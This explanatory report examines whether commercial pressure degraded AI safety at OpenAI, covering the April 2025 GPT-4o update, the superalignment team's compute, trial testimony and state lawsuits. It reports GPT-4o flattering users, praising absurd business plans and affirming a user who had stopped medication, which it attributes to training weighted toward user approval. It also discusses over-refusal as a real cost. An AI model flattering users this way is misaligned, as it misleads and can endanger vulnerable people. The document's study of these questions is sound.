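# Cases where commercial incentives degraded AI model safety

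## What the claim means and how a case is judged

A company that sells access to an AI chatbot earns more when people like the chatbot, keep using it, and get its new version before a competitor's. Former employees and a growing number of US states claim that this incentive has sometimes made AI models less safe. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, then began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update because trial users responded well, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

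In this debate, commercial pressure means the influence of revenue, user numbers, investors or a rival's launch on a decision. Model safety covers both how well a released model avoids harming its users and other people, and how well the developer checked this before release. A developer that halves its testing has lowered its model's safety by this definition even if the model turns out to be harmless, because nobody knew that at release.

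### How a chat model reaches its users

The developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. At this stage the model can complete a document but is often poor at conversation. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how it answers people.

OpenAI describes two steps in its post-training. It first trains the model to imitate examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Such a score is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave.

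Whether training favours honesty or flattery depends largely on how heavily each signal counts. For example, suppose a user is proud of a bad business plan, and two answers are scored on invented scales from 0 to 1. An answer that points out the flaw gets 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for user approval. An answer that praises the plan gets 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for approval. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.52. If accuracy carries 40% and approval 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.52, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intends it. The result is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or of their own interests.

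Post-training also teaches the model a refusal policy, the rules for which requests it declines. These rules can be too strict as well as too loose. Refusing harmless requests, or others that deserve a helpful answer, is a defect called over-refusal. A company that loosens its refusal policy may therefore be improving its model, so the loosening alone is not evidence that the model got worse.

In pre-release testing, a developer checks a model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before offering it to users. In spring 2025, OpenAI ran these checks alongside automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and "vibe checks", long sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and measured deception and the invention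 of false facts mainly to track its progress over time. It checked its most advanced models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its Preparedness Framework is its policy on testing for such severe risks and on the safeguards required before release. With a big launch, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the safety tests and their results.

A model that gets this far goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Companies also track engagement metrics, such as daily active users or the share of users who return. All of these show which version people prefer, but they show little about which version is good for them unless someone adds a measure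 of that.

After release, the developer monitors the model and can change its standing instructions or restore an older version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and each required a decision to launch or wait. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by then, so even a slight change in the model's manner would reach a great many people.

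### Where money enters

The clearest financial figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. It filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that its revenue reached $16.29 billion in the first half of that year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and that most customers pay according to how much they use the models. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, Muppidi and Hirsch write in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. The two arrangements create somewhat different incentives. Under usage pricing, every additional task brings in more revenue, while a subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for chatting longer but may cancel if the product stops pleasing them.

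Growth in the number of individual users can be worth a good deal to Anthropic even if those users pay little, because people try Claude on their own and then press for it at work, where the larger contracts are. Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in the filing, a phrase that The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* highlights.

Investors expect that growth, and in anticipation of it Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, and Anthropic must pay it regardless of how its business performs.

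Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a launch for two more months of testing would take up part of the short period in which a model sells best. Anthropic told investors that its own safety precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Such warnings show that the pressure exists and that the company knows of it, but not that anyone gave way to it.

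### Four questions to ask of a case

1. Was there commercial pressure?
2. Did an identifiable decision follow from it?
3. Did the model's behaviour, or the testing of it, get worse by some measure?
4. Would the decision have gone otherwise without the pressure?

Commercial pressure is nearly always present in this industry, so finding it proves little. It is harder to find an identifiable decision, meaning one with a date, a person who made it and an alternative they rejected. A general complaint about a company's culture does not meet that standard. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident that July in which experimental OpenAI models reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, according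 to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that all the main laboratories face. Bonta may be right about the culture, but the charge is difficult to test until someone connects it to a particular choice. Even with the April 2025 update, some details of the decision were still unclear three months later, when four former government technologists wrote about it for Georgetown Law. Their *Tech Brief* (2025) lists as open questions who authorised the release and what threshold the update had to meet.

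Showing that something got worse requires the same measurement from before and after the change. It could be the share of false opinions a model endorses, the share of dangerous requests it declines, or the number of days testers had. Often nobody took the measurement. For example, OpenAI's launch process in April 2025 had no test for sycophancy, so it produced no figure to compare with the previous version.

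The hardest thing to establish is whether the company would have decided differently without commercial pressure, because nobody can rerun the decision without it. Motives are also mixed. A thumbs-up is evidence both that an answer helped and that the customer will stay. A public library with a free chatbot would probably collect the same ratings and could make the same mistake with them. OpenAI attributes its own error to weak tests and misread feedback, and does not mention revenue. Its explanation may be complete, or it may include only what the company was comfortable disclosing.

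People also disagree about what OpenAI would have looked like without commercial pressure. Sam Altman, its chief executive, testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If so, without that pressure OpenAI might have built no model at all, rather than a less hurried one. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted under cross-examination that commercial products require great computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

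Comparing a case with other decisions helps a little. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was racing to meet demand. Commercial pressure therefore does not dictate the outcome, though a company that resists it once may yield the next time. The best evidence would be a record from the time of the decision, such as a message in which one person asks for a longer test and another refuses because of the launch date.

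Harm from a chatbot is not enough to show that commercial incentives made it less safe, because nearly every widely used chatbot is a commercial product. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A ruling for the parents on that point would establish that the chatbot contributed to his death, but the fault in the chatbot might still have come from a commercial decision, a danger that no tester had thought of, or the limits of current training methods. Financial incentives can also favour safety, because harm can expose a company to large claims. Oregon alone is asking OpenAI for at least $2 billion.

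### What each kind of evidence can prove

Each claim has one of four evidence grades: admitted, sworn, reported or alleged. One case usually contains claims of several grades.

A claim is *admitted* when the company has stated it. Admissions are the strongest evidence when the facts embarrass the company, since OpenAI, for example, had little reason to invent its own testers' doubts. Admissions are weaker evidence about motives and repairs, because the company chooses what to disclose. Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes after the April 2025 update and had not arranged for independent verification.

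*Sworn* claims come from testimony. Much of it dates from spring 2026, when a jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's suit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission. Witnesses testify under oath and are cross-examined, so their testimony is good evidence of what they saw and believed. Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, said that the board had come to doubt what Altman told it. Neither could speak with the same authority about why someone else made a decision, and details can be wrong. Georgetown Law says the superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, dissolved in May 2024, but The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony says it ended in late 2024.

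Expert testimony needs particular care. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept the release of a model without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo that way, so his opinion is not evidence that Altman did. Witnesses on the other side had interests too. Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, acknowledged a stake in the company worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). OpenAI also played parts of McCauley's deposition to show that its leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict on Musk's claims does not settle whether most of the individual statements about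 safety were true.

*Reported* claims are those that journalists publish from their sources. The Financial Times, for example, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Such reporting can reveal decisions that nobody will discuss on the record, but readers cannot question an unnamed source, who may know only part of the story or hold a grudge. A reported claim is much more credible if a named person or a document confirms it.

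A claim is *alleged* when someone makes it in a lawsuit. A complaint states what one side hopes to prove and proves nothing by itself, but the lawsuits contain the most direct versions of the causal claim. Oregon alleges that the push for more users led OpenAI to make ChatGPT overly affirming, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. Eight other states sued on 14 October 2026 and described the sycophancy of OpenAI's models as a way to raise engagement. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that those eight suits share counsel and large identical passages, so they count for much less than eight independent accusations. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and a state could presumably win on that charge without showing why the product was flawed.

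A complaint may also quote evidence that is stronger than its own allegations. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state's June 2026 complaint cites an email to OpenAI's board from Jan Leike, then head of the superalignment team, who wrote that the company was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". If the email is genuine, it records what a senior insider thought at the time. But it concerns the company's priorities in general, and someone would still have to link it to a particular launch.

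All the episodes below took place at OpenAI. Most of the dates come from Georgetown Law, and the row on GPT-4o's launch comes from Florida's complaint. The grade applies to the change, not to the reason for it, which usually rests on weaker evidence.

| Date | Company | What changed | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Moved the launch of GPT-4o up to the day before a rival's release | Alleged |
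| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its superalignment team | Sworn |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI | Launched its Deep Research tool before publishing the safety report | Reported |
| 10 April 2025 (date of the report) | OpenAI | Cut the time and resources for safety testing | Reported |
| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI | Launched GPT-4.1 before publishing a safety report | Reported |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Revised its Preparedness Framework, removing mass manipulation from the risks it covers before release | Admitted |
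| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI | Released a more sycophantic GPT-4o | Admitted |

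## Three views of the episodes

Most of the events in that table are largely undisputed, but people disagree about what caused them and whether they left anyone worse off. Many former OpenAI employees believe that commercial pressure predictably lowers safety. When OpenAI concedes a fault, it describes a mistake that it had strong business reasons to correct. Others argue that much of what critics call lower safety was the removal of needless refusals, and that those refusals hurt people too. These views can overlap. Someone could think that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o but was right to let ChatGPT answer more questions.

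### Commercial pressure predictably lowers safety

People who make this claim think that, over many decisions, a company that depends on revenue and must keep up with rivals will predictably give safety work less time, fewer people and less computing power than it would without that dependence. Some of them also think that OpenAI's leaders are careless or dishonest, but the claim does not require this.

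Jan Leike made the best-known statement of this view. He led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, until he resigned on 17 May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point.

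He had already told the board something similar. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes his email about product and revenue coming first, in which he also wrote that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and that alignment and safety came third, behind work to make the models more capable. (Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend.) The complaint gives no date for the email and cites a New Yorker article as its source, so the quotation's accuracy depends on the magazine's reporting. The state's lawyers also claim in a footnote that the rushed review of GPT-4o drove Leike and Sutskever out, but that explanation is too simple to fit Leike's own account of a long disagreement.

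Other former employees have said much the same. William Saunders, who worked on the superalignment team, said that OpenAI put newer, shinier products first. The Florida Attorney General combines that remark with one about meeting the shipping date, which Saunders made in a different article. In June 2024, several former employees signed an open letter warning that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2025 that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

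These judgements are general, and most do not concern an identifiable decision. The dispute about the superalignment team's computing power is more specific.

### The promised 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. The team got a much smaller share through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, but the leadership routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.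 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team which reading was correct. On the last reading, OpenAI could still have been on schedule when it disbanded the team after about ten months. But it then no longer had the team that was supposed to receive the large final share.

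The Florida Attorney General alleges that the team got only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on its oldest machines. That figure is hard to compare with the promise, which covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had tripled since then, 5% of the original compute would be less than 2% of the new total. The refused requests are better evidence, since several people described them and each was someone's decision.

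According to the complaint, researchers on the team believed the refusals happened because OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. They may have been right, but Kahn's sources offer another explanation. In November 2023, Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Five sources said the team's difficulties got worse after that, and sources also said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. On this account, the team suffered partly because its leader had lost a power struggle. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start, which would be better explained by a low priority for safety than by revenge or neglect after the failed attempt to remove Altman.

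OpenAI said it had changed how it did safety work. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They favoured testing the models then in development over theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. OpenAI also said it had moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Holmes defended this change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, although he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A contributor to Lawfare thought the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes too far, since a company can care about a danger and still disagree with its own researchers about how to study it. But a preference for practical testing does not explain why OpenAI promised the compute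 so publicly and then turned down requests for it.

Money also affected who was willing to talk. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back vested shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it would change the paperwork. Until then, former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public complaints before May 2024 is poor evidence that there were no problems.

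### What the trial added

Some of these people testified under oath in Musk's suit against OpenAI, but the suit was a poor place to settle the question. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Evidence about safety was relevant only where it concerned OpenAI's charitable mission.

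Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. She told the jury that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. Piedmont Exedra reported that she could have applied for other posts but saw none where she could continue the work, and that she thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. The questions about computing power in her cross-examination implied that OpenAI had to sell products to pay for its research.

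Natasha McCauley's evidence concerned OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to resist commercial pressure. She had joined it in 2018, believing that the nonprofit structure would protect the company from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she described Altman's resistance to oversight as well as the directors' doubts about his honesty. By late 2023 she doubted that the board had meaningful control over the for-profit business. If she was right, one of the main checks on commercial pressure had stopped working. However, she was describing dishonesty, and a chief executive may mislead a board for reasons other than money.

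Mira Murati gave the most specific testimony about safety procedures. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026). Her testimony comes close to identifying a decision, because it involves a named person and a particular safeguard, but it does not show why Altman wanted the exemption, if he did, or whether the review would have found anything. Murati was not simply a hostile witness, since in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*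 (2026) reported.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them. She worked for Musk's company Neuralink when she testified and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs more support than Murati's. Witnesses also discussed the use of GPT-4 in India, which is described below with the cases on testing.

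OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's motives more than the facts about safety. His company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), William Savitt, who cross-examined Musk, suggested that he worried about safety mainly when somebody else was in charge and was at least as interested in profit as OpenAI's team was. The judge also remarked, out of the jury's hearing, that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. These are reasons to discount what Musk said, but they have little bearing on Campbell or Murati, who had no obvious interest in his winning.

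Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, was also a defendant, and its lawyer Randall Jackson made the best case at the trial for commercial success. He pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on charities, whether OpenAI could not afford to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer replied that a diligent board could have secured even more. In this exchange, the two sides barely disagreed about the value of money to OpenAI, and neither man addressed whether earning it had changed how the company tested its models.

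On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. According to DW, the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

### Two models of how pressure lowers safety

The testimony is mostly about particular people at one company, but two formal models give a reason to expect the same result elsewhere, even from people with good intentions.

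The first view comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. They considered an employee whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on the tests and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which the school also values but cannot easily score.

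A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a product team divides its day between raising user approval (*a* hours) and looking for harms that appear slowly (*s* hours). The team finds both kinds of work worthwhile, which is worth 3 points an hour to it. The company adds a bonus of *w* points for each hour spent on approval, because approval is what it can measure. Long hours are tiring, and time spent on one task makes the other more tiring as well. The team's benefit from its day is then

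(3 + *w*)*a* + 3*s* − ½*a*² − ½*s*² − ½*as*

The first two terms represent what the team gets from its work, and the other three represent its fatigue. The team does best when the gain from one more hour on either task equals the added fatigue, so 3 + *w* = *a* + ½*s* for approval and 3 = *s* + ½*a* for safety. Solving these equations gives *a* = 2 + 4*w*/3 and *s* = 2 − 2*w*/3.

| Bonus for approval | Hours on approval | Hours on slow harms |
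|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

Nobody in this example wants less safety. The team values the work as much as before and works longer hours. Everything seems to be improving to the company because the only number it collects is going up.

Holmström and Milgrom's full model also allows for noisy measurements and for employees who dislike uncertain pay. They concluded that an employer who cares about the unmeasured task should often weaken the reward for the measured one, and in some cases pay a flat salary. They also recommended putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. On that reasoning, OpenAI was right to create a separate superalignment team and took a risk when it moved the researchers elsewhere. However, the model leaves out whatever the researchers gained by working more closely with the people who build the AI systems.

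The argument holds only if the two tasks compete for the same time or attention and nobody measures the safety work. If looking for harms also made the product more popular, the bonus could increase both. And once a company measures sycophancy and rewards low scores, avoiding sycophancy is no longer an unmeasured task. Training a chatbot has a similar structure, with a reward signal in place of the bonus, but experiments are needed to show whether approval and honesty compete there.

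The second model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford University, describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

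Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has safety level *s* and a capability lead of *d*. The trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so a victory is worth almost *s* − *d* to it. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's success. It therefore gains by overtaking whenever *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below *d*/*e*.

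For instance, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. Better information can increase it too, because teams that know how close the race is have more reason to cut corners.

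This model needs stronger assumptions than the first one. It assumes that the race happens once, only one team can win, every precaution slows a team down, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour, defended one of these assumptions at the trial, describing a "winner take all" contest in which the first company to build AGI would gain a large and growing lead, AP reported. That may be true of AGI, but it does not describe an ordinary chatbot launch well. If Google had released its model a day before GPT-4o, OpenAI would have lost some attention but kept its customers. The model also applies to teams with no interest in money, such as two rival governments. At most it shows that competition can lower safety, and commercial pressure is one source of competition.

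### The episodes were mistakes, and companies correct mistakes

OpenAI's defenders accept the same facts but doubt that such a general explanation is needed. They argue that a developer adjusts several reward signals at once and cannot fully predict how the model will behave. When the developer gets the balance wrong, customers complain and it fixes the problem, because a chatbot that misleads people is a bad product.

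OpenAI says it does not want to hold people's attention for its own sake. In August 2025, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came to do. A good answer may well shorten the visit. But OpenAI also wrote that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them, although people also return to a tool because they have become dependent on it.

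The company also argues that it has to release models to make them safe. Altman said at a TED conference in April 2025 that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by putting them into the world "while the stakes are relatively low", a remark that the Florida Attorney General quotes against him. The reasoning is sensible up to a point. A few hundred testers cannot anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot. A company that releases modest models early can find their faults and improve its safeguards before it has a model capable of doing much worse. On this view, a shorter test before release may be reasonable, because the most informative test comes afterwards.

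Florida answers that the stakes are not low, and its complaint lists people who died after using ChatGPT. Altman's argument holds only if early harms are small and reversible, and the company notices them quickly and acts on them. It could hold for a wrong answer about a recipe but fail for a conversation about suicide.

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made the case for self-correction for products in general. They argued that a firm with a good reputation can charge more than its costs, and that it loses this future income if customers discover it has lowered its quality. The firm will keep its quality up as long as the future income is worth more than what it would save by cheating.

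Suppose a developer's loyal customers bring in $10 million a month more than they cost, and skipping a set of tests would gain it $50 million once. If the company discounts future income by 1% a month, its customers' loyalty is worth $1 billion today. Skipping the tests is profitable only if the chance that customers find out and leave is below 5%, so the profit motive also gives the company a strong reason to run them.

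Klein and Leffler's argument works best when buyers can tell afterwards that they got a bad product. A business that uses a model to write software will notice if the code does not run, and it can switch to a competitor. A lonely person whom a chatbot flatters may give it a higher rating. Other victims, such as someone whom a user attacks, were never customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of those harms, but they come late. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for faults that annoy customers but much weaker for faults that please them, such as sycophancy.

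Defenders have good reason to dispute the word "predictably", because companies have also released models that irritated customers by refusing ordinary requests. If commercial pressure explained everything, companies would always err towards pleasing their users.

### Much of the loosening removed needless refusals

According to this argument, refusals can hurt people, so critics are wrong to treat a refusal as the safe outcome and every relaxation of the rules as a loss. A nurse may need to know the dangerous dose of a drug, as may a parent who has found an open bottle. A novelist may want to write about abuse, and a survivor may want to talk about it. Someone in distress who gets only a telephone number may conclude that even a machine does not want to hear from them. Some of these people will then turn to a forum or a less careful chatbot.

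AI companies accept this reasoning in principle. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and treats excessive caution as having real downsides, not as a safe default.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 1,000 questions about drug doses, of which 990 are harmless and 10 come from people who intend harm. Under a strict policy, it declines 300 of the harmless questions and 9 of the dangerous ones. Under a looser policy, it declines 30 and 7. The looser policy therefore answers 270 more harmless questions and 2 more dangerous ones. It is an improvement if wrongly refusing 135 harmless questions is worse than answering one dangerous question.

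The argument supports looser rules on some subjects, such as cough medicine, where the looser policy may well be better. It doesn't support them for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single mistake there could outweigh any number of needless refusals. Improving the model's judgement would be better than lowering its standards, since it could reduce needless refusals without letting more dangerous questions through. A model that became better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones might decline only 30 harmless questions and still decline 9 of the dangerous ones.

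People who hold this view can admit that the company loosened its rules to win customers. Customers dislike needless refusals, so commercial pressure sometimes serves the public's interest too. They judge the change by who gained and who lost from it. A company may count only those who gained, because people who are wrongly refused complain or leave, while people harmed by a looser answer may never connect the harm with the rule.

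### Where the views part

Five disagreements separate these positions, and evidence can at least narrow each of them.

1. Did the company override a warning? If nobody foresaw the problem, a mistake is the better explanation. If someone described the danger and a manager launched anyway to keep a date, commercial pressure becomes much more plausible. It matters how definite the warning was, since nearly every launch worries somebody and most of those worries come to nothing.

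2. Does training a model for approval cause harm? The multitask model gives a reason to expect it, but only if pleasing users and serving them really compete. Researchers can test this by training the same model with different rewards and comparing the results. If a model flatters people just as much without rewards for approval, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the human writing it learned from.

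3. Do shorter tests miss dangers? Less testing lowers model safety by definition here, but whether users are worse off depends on what the missing weeks would have found and whether automated tests can find it faster. It also depends on whether the company can repair the harm from whatever it discovers after release.

4. Are looser rules less safe? Answering this takes the rates of needless refusals and of dangerous answers, before and after the change, and some judgement about how serious each error is. Critics tend to publish examples of dangerous answers, and companies tend to publish complaints about refusals. Neither set is enough by itself.

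5. Do companies correct themselves? Withdrawing a model that customers dislike proves little, because any business would do it. A better test is a model that many customers love and that harms a minority of them. Then the company has to give up revenue to fix the problem, and it matters whether it does so before journalists, courts or regulators force the issue.

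## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user approval against testers' doubts

OpenAI has acknowledged that it released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had doubts about the model. It is less clear whether those doubts amounted to a safety warning, or whether OpenAI set them aside for commercial reasons.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own explanations, published on 29 April and 2 May 2025, and from a New York Times investigation that November. The investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

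### How OpenAI chose the update

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in 2022 after working on consumer products at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, he said, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

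OpenAI had already released at least one update mainly because people liked it. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, the company announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, and admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the new answers differed from the old ones. OpenAI could therefore measure whether a change in the model's manner was popular well before it could describe the change.

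For the April 2025 update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and intuition. They gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests to small groups of users. Staff came to call the best performer HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

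### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. In its release notes, OpenAI described GPT-4o as more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Altman also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise, and promised a fix.

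Over the weekend, OpenAI watched the early usage figures and feedback. Many of its most vocal users were annoyed. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The programmer Simon Willison's favourite example was a Reddit post whose author said that ChatGPT had described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and advised investing $30,000 in it.

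Other examples were more worrying. A user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Georgetown Law collected this exchange and several others, including one in which the model insisted after an hour of conversation that the user was a divine messenger. These reports came from users, some of whom were trying to provoke the model, and a screenshot may not show what the user wrote earlier. But OpenAI did not dispute the general pattern, and it acknowledged that the model had also urged impulsive actions.

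By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, while the ChatGPT teams met in an impromptu war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. By late Tuesday everyone was using the older model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

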